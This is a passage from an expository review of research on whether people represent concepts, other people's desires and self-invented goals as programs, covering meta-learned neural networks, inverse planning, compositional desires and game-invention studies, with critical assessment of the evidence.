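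*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) applied the method to 56 artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. One consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. After practising on other languages, the network learned the 56 languages almost as well as a symbolic Bayesian learner that builds rules from primitives. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples. The trained network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner could take up to seven days. The network was therefore fast enough to learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, which was not practical for the Bayesian learner.

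Critics dispute how closely the network resembles a Bayesian learner. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, point out that McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after a few passes through the examples. With more training, the network increasingly memorised the examples and got worse at predicting new strings, especially in languages that allow many different strings. A learner with a real preference for simple rules should resist memorising the examples.

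They also tested the network on strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, it scored perfectly on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, and 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right for any number of As.

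Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that networks trained by meta-learning pick up useful mechanisms, such as counters, instead of a general preference for simplicity. They compare these mechanisms to cognitive primitives. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. So a network can learn much as a Bayesian model does on familiar kinds of problem without having the same prior.

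### Levels of explanation

Some of the researchers behind the program models now think that both kinds of explanation could be right, including Thomas Griffiths, who helped develop Rational Rules, and Brenden Lake, who led the work on handwritten characters. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues, argues that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly is no longer good evidence that the mind works with symbols, because neural networks can now do these things too.

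They suggest reconciling the two accounts using three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and an ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. We can explain a bird's flight by describing how wings produce lift or by describing feathers, muscles and bones, and neither explanation makes the other unnecessary. Similarly, a program could describe what people compute when they learn a concept, while a neural network describes how they do it.

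This fits the original hypothesis fairly well, since Goodman and colleagues left open which steps people use to reason. But it also weakens the claim that concepts are programs, because if programs only describe the problem, people need not have any in their heads. Claims that people search through programs, or store parts of them for later, are about the algorithmic level and need separate evidence.

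Symbols still have an important role in this reconciliation. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. The networks that imitate Bayesian learners were trained on problems generated from grammars that researchers had written. Their success shows that a network can acquire a preference for certain rules, but not how a child would acquire it. Large language models also train on trillions of words, while a child hears between 10 million and 100 million.

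### Symbols inside networks

A network could also succeed because it has developed symbols. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for such symbols in several kinds of network, including seven language models. They tested whether they could approximate a network's vectors for a sentence by binding each word to a role, such as subject or object, and adding up the results. The example about presidents uses a similar method.

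They studied the model GPT-OSS in the most detail, using tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. When they replaced its vectors for the input with the approximations, its accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

They then changed individual parts. For example, given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the part representing 3 and added one representing 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Changes of this kind worked 98 percent of the time. They also moved the word "polite" from one noun to another, so that the model treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of change, the model responded as expected 90 percent of the time on average. This is strong evidence that the model uses the structure, because otherwise changing it would not affect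 the answers.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks come close to using symbols but do not quite do so. In another test, they trained a second network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model produces for the full stop at the end. It reconstructed 71 percent of the sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's vectors. It reconstructed 96 percent from the cleaner approximations of those vectors, which suggests that the originals contain a noisy version of the same structure.

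The best-known recent defence of the language of thought is *The Best Game in Town* (2023), by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum. They list six features that a language-like format should have: separate parts, parts that keep their identity when they change roles, the ability to attribute properties to things, logical operations such as "not" and "or", support for many kinds of inference, and the ability to represent abstract information. They argue that these features tend to appear together in studies of how adults perceive objects, how infants and animals reason, and how people make quick intuitive judgements.

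The breadth of this evidence matters because much of it comes from outside the rule-learning experiments that program models were designed to explain. Some of it comes from infants and animals, who have no training in computer code. But the evidence supports structured representations in general more than probabilistic programs in particular. McCoy and colleagues found at least one of the six properties in networks made entirely of vectors, where the same word can move from one role to another. So a mind that uses vectors could still have a language of thought.

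### Did researchers choose models that fit?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection in 2013. They argued that supporters of probabilistic models tend to report tasks on which people reason well and overlook similar tasks on which they don't. For example, people are fairly good at predicting whether a tower of blocks will fall but make systematic mistakes about other simple physical situations. Marcus and Davis also argued that researchers choose a model's assumptions after seeing the results, such as whether people always give the most probable answer or choose answers in proportion to their probability.

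Goodman and several colleagues replied that probabilistic models are precise hypotheses that other researchers can test. They accepted that criticisms of particular models were worth considering, but denied that the criticisms revealed a systematic problem with the approach.

The objection is stronger against the work on alien figures, where the researchers fitted the model to the judgements it was supposed to explain, than against the Ping-Pong experiments, where the model kept the same concepts when a commentator was added. It also applies to neural networks. Lake and Baroni trained their network to make human-like errors, and Well and colleagues argue that McCoy and Griffiths chose a measure that favoured their network. Researchers on both sides could answer the objection by fixing their models before collecting data and including tasks on which they expect people to do badly.

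### Findings that could separate the views

Errors would be more informative if researchers had not designed either model to make them. Griffiths and colleagues recommend using tasks unlike anything in a network's training data and comparing people's mistakes, reaction times and explanations as well as their accuracy.

The length of a rule might also distinguish the theories. According to the program account, a rule is hard to learn if it takes many primitives to express. For a network trained by meta-learning, a rule is hard if similar ones were rare in its training. Long rules are usually also rare, because a grammar that favours short rules produces long ones less often. Researchers could separate the effects of length and rarity by training a network mostly on long rules. If people given similar practice still found short rules easier, that would favour the program account, although the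 comparison would have to allow for concepts they had already stored.

An effect of learning order is not enough to show that people store and reuse programs, because neural networks can show it too. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans*, a network trained through meta-learning could apply rules to new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it learned the rules better when practice came in blocks than when it was mixed. The evidence for programs would be stronger if practising one concept made it easier to learn every later concept that contains it, but not concepts that merely look similar.

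A related test is to change part of a concept after someone has learned it. Suppose a person has learned "flurb" (even and greater than 10) and then "square or flurb", and the experimenter says that a flurb must now be greater than 20. If the larger concept refers to the smaller one, as a program can refer to a function, the person should immediately stop accepting 12 but still accept 16, because it is square. Someone who had stored the larger concept as a set of examples would need to relearn it. But a network that can look up the new definition might also pass, so success would be evidence for reusable parts but wouldn't show what format they take.

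Brain recordings could provide more direct evidence. If the brain binds words to roles as GPT-OSS does, the difference between its activity for "dogs" as subject and as object should resemble the corresponding difference for "cats". McCoy and colleagues say their method could test this, but nobody has yet used it this way. A positive result would show that the brain's activity has symbolic structure, but not whether the brain uses that structure to run anything like a probabilistic program.

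## Do people understand other people's desires as programs?

The experiments so far asked how people represent things they can see or hear, such as shapes, letters and numbers of objects. Desires are harder to study, because an observer has to infer them from a person's actions. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states "theory of mind".

### Working backwards from actions

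Suppose Bob leaves his house and walks north. There is a café to the north and a bakery to the east. He probably wants to go to the café, because walking north would be a poor way of reaching the bakery. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this reasoning with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

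The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right comes from a model of planning. The model penalizes each step until the agent reaches the goal, so the best plan is the shortest route. It assumes that people usually, but not always, follow that plan. Suppose Bob steps towards his goal 80 percent of the time and towards the other place 20 percent of the time. If both goals were equally likely at first, one step north makes the café 80 percent probable and a second makes it 94 percent probable. But if a wall forced him to walk north to reach either place, those steps would not be evidence for either goal.

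This is called inverse planning because it runs a model of planning in reverse. Baker and colleagues tested it in three experiments with figures moving around simple mazes, and the results supported the idea that people infer goals in roughly this way.

In the simplest version, a goal is a single state of the world, such as being at the café. Baker and colleagues thought this too rigid, so they also tried goals that change and goals that include a stop along the way. For example, a woman who suddenly turns round in the street may have changed her mind or may have just posted a letter.

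Even these goals can't express some ordinary desires. Suppose Bob wants coffee and milk, or else tea, and then a scone. If a model puts a reward at each place where he can get one of these things, it will predict that milk is worth something to him without coffee, and that he still wants tea after he has had his coffee. It also can't require that the scone comes last. A modeller could solve this by recording everything Bob has had and rewarding only certain records, but the model would then need a list of all the acceptable records, which a program can describe in one line.

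### Desires built from "and", "or" and "then"

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, proposed that observers represent desires as programs of this kind. Their grammar starts with simple goals, such as reaching a particular place, and combines them using And, Or and Then. Bob's desire becomes:

```
(then (or (and coffee milk) tea)
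      scone)
```

As in the Rational Rules model of concept learning, shorter expressions have a higher prior probability. The model gets from a desire to actions in three steps:

1. It lists the intentions that would satisfy the desire. An intention is a series of goals in a fixed order. Bob has three possible intentions: tea, scone; coffee, milk, scone; or milk, coffee, scone.
2. It chooses an intention. The utility of an intention, U(I), is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of reaching each goal. The probability of choosing intention I is proportional to exp(U(I)/τ). When τ is small, the agent nearly always chooses the intention with the highest utility, and when τ is large, it chooses worse ones more often.
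3. It plans an efficient route to each goal in turn.

An observer who sees the actions A can then work out the probability of each desire D:

P(D | A) ∝ P(D) × Σ P(A | I) × P(I | D)

The sum runs over all the intentions that would satisfy the desire.

The researchers tested the model with 33 people recruited online, who saw 19 maps. Each map had three locations, A, B and C, and showed the route an agent had taken over one day (eight maps) or two (11 maps). For each map, participants rated three possible desires from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely"). The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92.

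In one scene, the agent goes to A and then to C. It might want "A then C", or it might want "A and C" in either order. Both desires fit the route, and their programs are equally long. But the two orders are equally easy, so an agent that wanted "A and C" would have gone to C first about half the time. The route is therefore better evidence for "A then C", which allows only one order. This is the size principle applied to courses of action instead of examples of a concept.

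The table works through the case with simplified numbers, assuming that each extra symbol in a program halves its prior probability and that an agent with several equally good options chooses between them at random.

| Desire | Relative prior | Chance of A, then C | Posterior after one day | Posterior after two identical days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
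| (A or B) then C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Participants also favoured "A then C", and they were more confident that the order mattered when the agent took the same route on two days.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues compared their model with a simpler one that had the same grammar and the same preference for short programs but no theory of how agents choose their intentions. In the simpler model, a desire either fits a route or doesn't, so "A then C" and "A and C" stay tied no matter how often the agent takes the same route. The simpler model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.80. The difference between the models was barely statistically reliable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.18.

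This comparison is good evidence that people consider what else an agent could have done. It is much weaker evidence that people represent desires as programs, because both models represented them that way. A stronger test would have included a third model without And, Or and Then.

The choice of desires also limits the result. Participants rated only the three desires to which the model assigned the highest probability, so they couldn't favour one that it ranked lower or could not express. They also read each desire as an English description, so they didn't have to work out its structure themselves. The researchers don't claim to have found the right primitives, and they suggest that people probably also use others, such as If, Any and Not.

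### Unfinished routes and factory procedures

Velez-Ginorio (2021), in *Compositional desires as compositional programs*, turned the model into a small programming language called Act, in which running a desire produces intentions and then actions. Act doesn't need And as a primitive, because "A and C" can be written as "(A then C) or (C then A)". Written this way, "and" is a longer program than "then", so the choice of primitives again matters.

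The thesis also clarifies how these desires are compositional. The intentions for "tea then a scone" can be built by putting the intentions for "tea" before those for "a scone". Joining Bob's routes from home to each item wouldn't give his actual movements, because his route to the scone depends on where he gets his tea.

The thesis describes the first experiment slightly differently. In its account, the possible desires came from those each model ranked highest, and the correlations were 0.91 for Act and 0.71 for the simpler model. This is a fairer way to choose the desires, although they still all came from the same grammar.

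Velez-Ginorio also reports two new experiments with 30 people each. In one, participants saw routes that stopped before the agent reached its last goal. If the agent had visited B and was heading towards C, people considered "B then C" much more likely than "B then A", because the agent's steps would have been an inefficient way to reach A. Act's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a model that ignored efficiency.

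In the other experiment, participants watched someone visit machines in a factory and inferred the correct maintenance procedure. The correlations were 0.96 for Act and 0.06 for the model that ignored efficiency. But participants were no longer inferring what anyone wanted, so Act may describe how people understand ordered tasks in general, with desires as one example. According to the 2017 paper, desires often get their structure from the world. Someone who wants to fire a water pistol has to fill it, pump it and pull the trigger in that order because of how the pistol works.

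### When one thing depends on another

Desires can also have structure that doesn't involve choices or sequences. For example, whether a cyclist wants another wheel depends on how many wheels and frames they already have. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, tested whether people take such relationships into account when they infer someone's preferences. They used three utility functions from economics:

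- Substitutes do the same job, like two brands of cherry soda. More of either is always useful.
- Complements work only together, like bicycle wheels and frames. Extra wheels are useless without another frame.
- Cobb-Douglas goods, named after two economists, work best in a certain ratio but are still useful in others. Days at the beach and days on a cruise might both improve a holiday, but each extra day at the beach adds less than the last.

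In one scenario, John chose a holiday with 3 beach days and 4 cruise days over one with 4 beach days and 2 cruise days. Participants then said whether he should choose a holiday with 5 days of each or one with 8 beach days and 2 cruise days. The table shows the utility of each new holiday under the three functions, where A and B are the numbers of beach and cruise days and α is a weight between 0 and 1, set to 0.5 here.

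| Relationship | Utility | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | αA + (1 − α)B | 5 | 5 |
| Complements | min(αA, (1 − α)B) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | A^α × B^(1−α) | 5 | 4 |

The function `min` returns the smaller of two numbers. An observer doesn't know α in advance but can learn about it from John's first choice. That choice is evidence about which good he prefers if the goods are substitutes, and about the ratio he needs if they are complements.

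The experiment had 480 participants and 11 scenarios, each with 16 different sets of quantities. People clearly treated complements differently from the other two kinds of goods. In three of the four complements scenarios, the complements function matched their answers best, with correlations of 0.86 or 0.87, compared with 0.23 to 0.41 for the substitutes function. But the researchers found no evidence that people distinguished between substitutes and Cobb-Douglas goods. The substitutes function matched best in all four substitutes scenarios and in two of the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios.

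People also may not have been calculating utilities. Bergen and colleagues tested simple rules of thumb, such as "choose the package with more of the good he prefers" and "choose the package closest to the ratio he chose last time". In 9 of the 11 scenarios, the better of these two rules matched people's answers at least as well as the best utility function. However, the utility functions better captured how strongly people favoured one package over another. The study therefore shows that people notice when goods have to go together, but not how they represent this.

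### Simpler preferences in children and adults

The evidence is stronger for simpler preferences, in which each feature of an option has its own value and the values add up. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, applied a model of this kind to several experiments with children. In one, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. When asked to pick the toy Squirrel liked, they chose a red disc an average of 0.96 times out of two if the box contained only red discs, 1.29 times if half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 times if only 18 percent were. Random picks would produce five red discs about once in 32 tries from the half-and-half box, but only about once in 5,300 tries from the 18 percent box.

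Children also pay attention to how consistently someone chooses. In another experiment, a puppet chose toy A over toy C all five times, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had chosen B more often in total, 86 percent of preschoolers thought it preferred A to B.

Younger children may assume that everyone likes the same things. Most children prefer crackers to raw broccoli. When an adult who had shown the opposite preference asked for food, only 12.5 percent of 14-month-olds offered broccoli, compared with 69 percent of 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children are reasoning sensibly from limited evidence. It is simpler to assume that everyone has the same preferences, and a child may need to see many choices before the differences between people justify a more complicated theory.

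Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested adults on a much larger set of choices. They asked 85 students to rank 47 choices. About half the students ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that someone liked a particular sweet, and the rest by how strongly it suggested that someone could tolerate a particular electric shock. For example, choosing one sweet over a bag of four others is strong evidence of liking it, while choosing a bag that contains it and three others over a single sweet is weak evidence. The order predicted by their utility model correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

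The researchers also tested a model that used up to ten features of the choices, such as the number of options turned down. For sweets, this model couldn't match the utility model even with all ten features. For shocks, it needed only two features to do better than the utility model, but the utility model did better on choices that the feature model hadn't been fitted to. For 21 of the 39 people in the analysis of the shock rankings, a single feature could explain their ranking better than the utility model, but it wasn't the same feature for everyone.

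In another experiment, 30 people considered a choice better evidence of a preference when someone had made it repeatedly. If they had expected others always to choose the best option, the repeated choices would have added no evidence beyond the first. People also use evidence other than the choice itself. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues studied how people learn from how long someone takes to decide, since a quick decision suggests a stronger preference (*Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, 2024).

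These studies support inverse planning more than they support the idea that people represent desires as programs. A list of values for different sweets is enough to explain the results of Jern and colleagues. They left goods that are worth more together, such as a Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player, for future work.

### Programs for beliefs and behaviour

Observers also have to consider what someone believes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) combines inverse planning with logical formulas to model how people judge statements about others' beliefs. A language model translates each statement into logic, and inverse planning is then used to estimate the statement's probability from the person's actions.

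*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) goes further and proposes that theory of mind is like a programming language, in which people write a new model for each situation. In one example, Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know where Ali works. If they happen to meet, she can infer that Ali's office is probably nearby and choose a bar near there the next day. A program in memo, the language the paper uses, can represent Zoe's reasoning about Ali's reasoning, which a single Bayesian network can't.

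An observer might also represent someone's behaviour as a program without representing their desire separately. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes an AI method in which a language model generates short Python programs that could have produced a person's actions, and Bayesian inference finds the most probable ones. Such a program might represent a neighbour putting the bins out every Tuesday as a routine, with no goal or planning. For familiar behaviour, this could be easier than working out what someone wants and how they plan to get it. So even good evidence that observers use programs wouldn't show that the programs represent desires.

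### Attributed and actual desires

All of these experiments provide evidence about how people interpret behaviour, not about what form a desire takes in the mind of the person who has it. The agent in the map experiments was a figure in a drawing and had no desires, but participants still judged whether it wanted "A then C".

The way people understand someone's desire could easily differ from the way that person's mind represents it. Someone who watches a dog fetch its lead and go to the door might conclude that it wants its lead and then a walk, when the dog may simply have learned one habit after another. Similarly, people can describe a friend's desire using "and", "or" and "then" even if the friend's mind represents it as a set of feelings about different options. Bergen and colleagues similarly assume that observers expect other people to act rationally, without claiming that people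 really do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people often have false beliefs and make inconsistent choices.

The evidence about observers might also apply to people's own desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer others' goals with the same mental machinery they use to plan their own actions. If so, a goal might have the same format whether it is one's own or someone else's. But their experiments didn't test this, and even if it is true, it wouldn't show that people represent wanting something in the same way as planning for it. For example, someone can plan a friend's shopping trip without wanting any of the shopping.

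Researchers sometimes treat evidence about how people infer others' desires as evidence about the desires themselves. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) says that people's goals are compositional and cites the study by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, which tested only how people infer the goals of others. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues conclude that Act predicts how people "act on and infer desires", because the formula for inferring a desire includes the probability that someone with that desire will act in a certain way. But in these experiments, that probability describes how the observer expects the agent to act. To find out whether people's own desires work this way, researchers would have to study the people who have them, for example by asking them to invent their own goals.

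## Can the goals people invent be written as programs?

People often set themselves goals for no practical reason. A man called Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space in one supermarket's car park. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied such goals in *Goals as reward-producing programs* by asking people to invent games. The researchers then wrote each game as a program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. Participants came up with these goals themselves, unlike the goals in the map experiments.

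### Inventing games in a virtual bedroom

Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom that contained balls, blocks, a bin, furniture and other objects. They had to invent a single-player game with a way of scoring it, using only what was in the room. They described the game in their own words and could then play and revise it. The final dataset contains 98 games, one from each person.

The researchers translated the games by hand into a language they had adapted from one for planning problems in AI. Every program has a scoring rule and at least one "preference". In this language, a preference is an event or outcome that the program looks for, such as a ball landing in a bin, and not a ranking of options. A program can also say how to set up the room and when the game ends. Here is one participant's game in simplified form:

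```
setup:
  a green golf ball stays near the door
  a dodgeball starts near the golf ball

preference ball-in-bin:
  once: the player holds a dodgeball while next to
        the door and the golf ball
  hold: the dodgeball is moving and nobody holds it
  once: the dodgeball is still and inside the bin

end:
  a dodgeball has landed twice, or
  three different objects have landed

scoring:
  10 × number of different dodgeballs
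       that satisfied ball-in-bin
```

The program goes through the record of play moment by moment. A condition marked `once` must be true for a single moment, while one marked `hold` must stay true until the next condition is met. The player can therefore pick up a dodgeball anywhere but must be next to the door to let go of it. If they throw three different dodgeballs and two land in the bin, the game ends and the program returns 20.

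Davidson and colleagues call this a reward-producing program. It makes no random choices, so it is not a probabilistic program. The study therefore tests whether goals have the structure of programs, which is only part of the probabilistic language of thought hypothesis.

In an earlier version of *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), the researchers checked the translations by running the programs on recordings of what participants did in the room. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own program and 56 satisfied every part. This suggests that the programs capture much of what people were trying to do, especially as nobody paid them to play well. But a program could pass this check and still leave out something the player cared about. Many games also involved throwing a ball, so people could have satisfied parts of each other's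 programs. A stricter check would test whether they satisfied their own programs more often than other people's.

### Common parts and rare ones

Writing the games as programs lets researchers count their parts. Davidson and colleagues ignored which objects a condition mentioned, so "the player holds a ball" and "the player holds a block" counted as the same structure. They found 126 structures, and the five most common accounted for 47.5 percent of all occurrences. Three of these five are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. Another 63 structures appeared only once. One participant, for instance, wanted players to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

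The researchers see this as evidence that people build new goals from common parts while being creative. People also showed some common sense about physics in the games they invented. They proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. One person who wanted players to throw a beach ball specified that it should land on top of the bin, because it was too big to fit inside.

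However, the researchers developed their language by looking for elements that recurred in people's descriptions, so some reuse was bound to appear in the programs. Ordinary writing also has a few very common words and many rare ones, so that pattern isn't unique to these programs. And because each person invented only one game, the results show that different people use similar parts, not that anyone stores a part and uses it again. The pattern-building experiments with "helpers" are better evidence that people store and reuse parts.

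### Generating new goals

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that invents games. It scores programs by how human-like they are and searches for ones that score well.

To judge a program, the model describes it using 89 features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Some concern its form, such as its length or whether it contains a redundant condition. Others concern its content, such as how many of its conditions participants had ever satisfied in the room. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

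f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

Here g is the game, φ₁ to φ₈₉ are its features, and θ₁ to θ₈₉ are the weights. The researchers call the total the game's fitness.

The model learns the weights by comparing the participants' games with damaged copies. To damage a game, the researchers deleted a random part of its program and replaced it with something else that the grammar allowed. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each game, or about 100,000 in total. Training adjusts the weights to increase

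exp(f(real)) / [exp(f(real)) + Σ exp(f(damaged))]

where the sum runs over a set of damaged games. If a real game has a fitness of 3 and we compare it with a single damaged game whose fitness is 1, the result is 0.88. Raising the real game's fitness, or lowering the damaged game's, would bring it closer to 1.

The model uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps a varied collection of games, because a search for the highest fitness alone would mostly find simple ball-throwing games. The collection has 2,000 slots, each for a different type of game. A game's type depends on whether it has a setup, how many preferences it has, and which of nine typical preferences they resemble. The search starts with random programs. At each step, it takes a game from the collection and changes part of it, sometimes by swapping in a part from another game. The new game gets the slot for its type if that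 slot is empty or holds a game with lower fitness.

After about six million attempts, every slot contained a game, and half had higher fitness than the median human game. When the researchers instead drew six million programs directly from the grammar, they filled only 251 slots, mostly with games far below the human range, even though they had matched the grammar's probabilities to the human games. So a grammar is not enough to explain which goals people invent. The model also needs information about which goals are physically possible and whether their parts belong together. When the researchers removed the two features based on what participants had done in the room, the proportion of games in which participants had achieved every part fell from 76 to 29 percent.

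### Do the new games seem human?

The researchers asked 100 other people to rate games without telling them where the games came from. Each person rated three games by participants, three "matched" games that the model had produced for the same slots, and three "unmatched" games from slots with no human game. This produced 892 sets of ratings after the researchers removed the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. For difficulty, 3 means "appropriately difficult".

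| Measure | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

In the main analysis, the human and matched games did not differ significantly on any of the seven measures. The unmatched games scored significantly lower for being easy to understand, fun to play, fun to watch and human-like.

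The matched games were not just copies of the human games. In 23 of the 30 pairs, no more than half of the recordings that satisfied some part of either game satisfied some part of both.

But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the games were equally good. Raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, which makes real differences hard to detect. When Davidson and colleagues adjusted for fitness, people rated the human games as more human-like than the matched ones, though the difference fell just short of significance. Raters also read descriptions by the language model GPT-4 instead of the participants' own words. This made the comparison fair, but may be one reason even the human games scored below 3 for being human-like.

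The unmatched games show that sensible parts can combine into a strange goal. In one, players throw dodgeballs into a bin and also put credit cards or CDs in it. They get 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of cards and CDs. The language can express this game as easily as an ordinary one, so a goal that can be written as a program isn't necessarily one that anyone would choose.

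### Are the programs in people's heads?

The study shows that researchers can write a wide range of invented games as programs, but it is weaker evidence that the people who invented the games represented them that way. Participants had to provide a scoring system, and the form asked for the setup, gameplay and scoring separately, so their answers were already laid out much like the programs. The researchers left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. They say they tried to be as faithful as possible to people's descriptions, but acknowledge that translating by hand can be arbitrary.

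The ratings don't settle the question either, because the researchers didn't compare their model with one that represents goals in some other way. They found it hard to imagine a version of their language that didn't build goals from parts. A neural network trained on written descriptions of games might produce equally convincing games, as neural networks have produced equally convincing handwritten characters.

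The raters also understood the participants' games without adopting them as goals. Even if people represent games as programs, something else must explain why one person tries to win and another doesn't.

### Goals in a physics game

A follow-up study by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, addressed some of these weaknesses. It used a computer game similar to Angry Birds, in which players choose the power and angle of a shot and watch a ball fly past obstacles such as conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Participants invented a goal for each of five levels, assigned points to different outcomes, and recorded at least six attempts. One goal awarded 10 points for landing in the top bin and 5 for clearing the conveyor belts without hitting the portal, and subtracted 5 for hitting the portal.

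The researchers ended up with 394 goals. A language model wrote the first draft of each program, and the researchers checked and corrected it. They also checked the programs against participants' own points and recorded attempts, which made the translations depend less on the researchers' judgement, although they had still designed the language the programs were written in.

People seem to have invented some goals without knowing how hard they would be. After trying their goals, they tended to rate those that needed a more precise shot as more difficult (a correlation of 0.22), but they hadn't done so beforehand.

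The researchers then tested whether a model could work out someone's goal from their shots. The model picked one goal from a set of two to eight that people had invented for the same level. For each goal, it calculated the score for all 36,000 combinations of power and angle, gave some credit to shots close to a good one, and assumed that players were more likely to take shots with higher scores. It started by treating all the goals as equally likely, then used inverse planning to infer the goal from the shots.

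The model did substantially better than chance no matter how many goals it had to choose from. With four goals, it beat the 25 percent chance rate on every level.

The researchers did not ask people to make the same inferences, so the results don't show how people recognise each other's goals. They also provide little evidence about whether goals are programs, because the model stopped using the programs once it had calculated the scores. A plain table with the same scores would have led to the same choices. Programs would matter more if the model had to come up with possible goals itself, which the researchers leave for future work.

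### Choosing which goal to pursue

If people don't work out how hard a goal is before choosing it, they need some other way to choose. Byers, Zhao and Niv propose that people could generate goals from a grammar of programs (*Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*). Planning how to reach every possible goal would take far too long, but a good grammar would tend to produce achievable ones.

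They illustrated this with a simulated puzzle called ShapeWorld. It has three shapes, each with one of three outlines, three shades and two textures, which gives 18³ = 5,832 possible arrangements. A player uses one shape to change another, which switches texture, moves closer to the first shape's shade, and usually takes on its outline. The player has to choose a target arrangement before knowing the starting one.

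An ideal planner works out how many steps each target would take on average, which means solving 5,832 planning problems. The program-based agent picks a short description at random, such as "three circles", and then picks an arrangement that fits it. The chance that it will choose arrangement s is

P(s) = Σ P(z) × P(s | z)

where the sum runs over every description z that the grammar can produce. Most of the planner's favourite targets were also favourites of the program-based agent, including arrangements in which all three shapes matched. They agreed much less about the rest.

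The agreement partly reflects the design of the puzzle. Byers and colleagues wrote a grammar that favours symmetrical arrangements, and each move tends to make one shape more like another. They acknowledge that the grammar would probably do badly if the shapes changed differently. They also tested only simulated agents and leave open whether people choose goals this way. Researchers could test this by giving people a version of ShapeWorld in which arrangements with short descriptions are hard to reach. If people still chose those arrangements, that would fit the proposal, although they might just like the look of symmetrical patterns.

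### Programs and reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, usually assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising future reward. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this way of expressing goals is inadequate both for people who want to give goals to machines and for agents that set their own.

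One difficulty with Gareth Wild's goal is that each parking space counts only the first time he parks in it, so the reward has to depend on a record of what he has already done, as with Bob's coffee and scone. A program can state this simply, and makes it easy to see which part to change if Wild decides to skip the disabled spaces or finish within a year.

Reward-producing programs also return a number, so the disagreement is mostly about what produces rewards, rather than whether goals involve them. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests that people learn efficiently by compressing complicated information about a goal into a stable reward function. People might use both forms, inventing or explaining a goal with a program, then relying on a simpler signal of success while practising. If so, asking people to describe their goals might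 lead to different conclusions about how they represent those goals than watching them learn.

### Goals without a clear test of success

Both studies of invented goals asked for goals that people could score. Many important goals are harder to define precisely. Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They also point out that people may understand the same goal differently, so one description may not correspond to one program.

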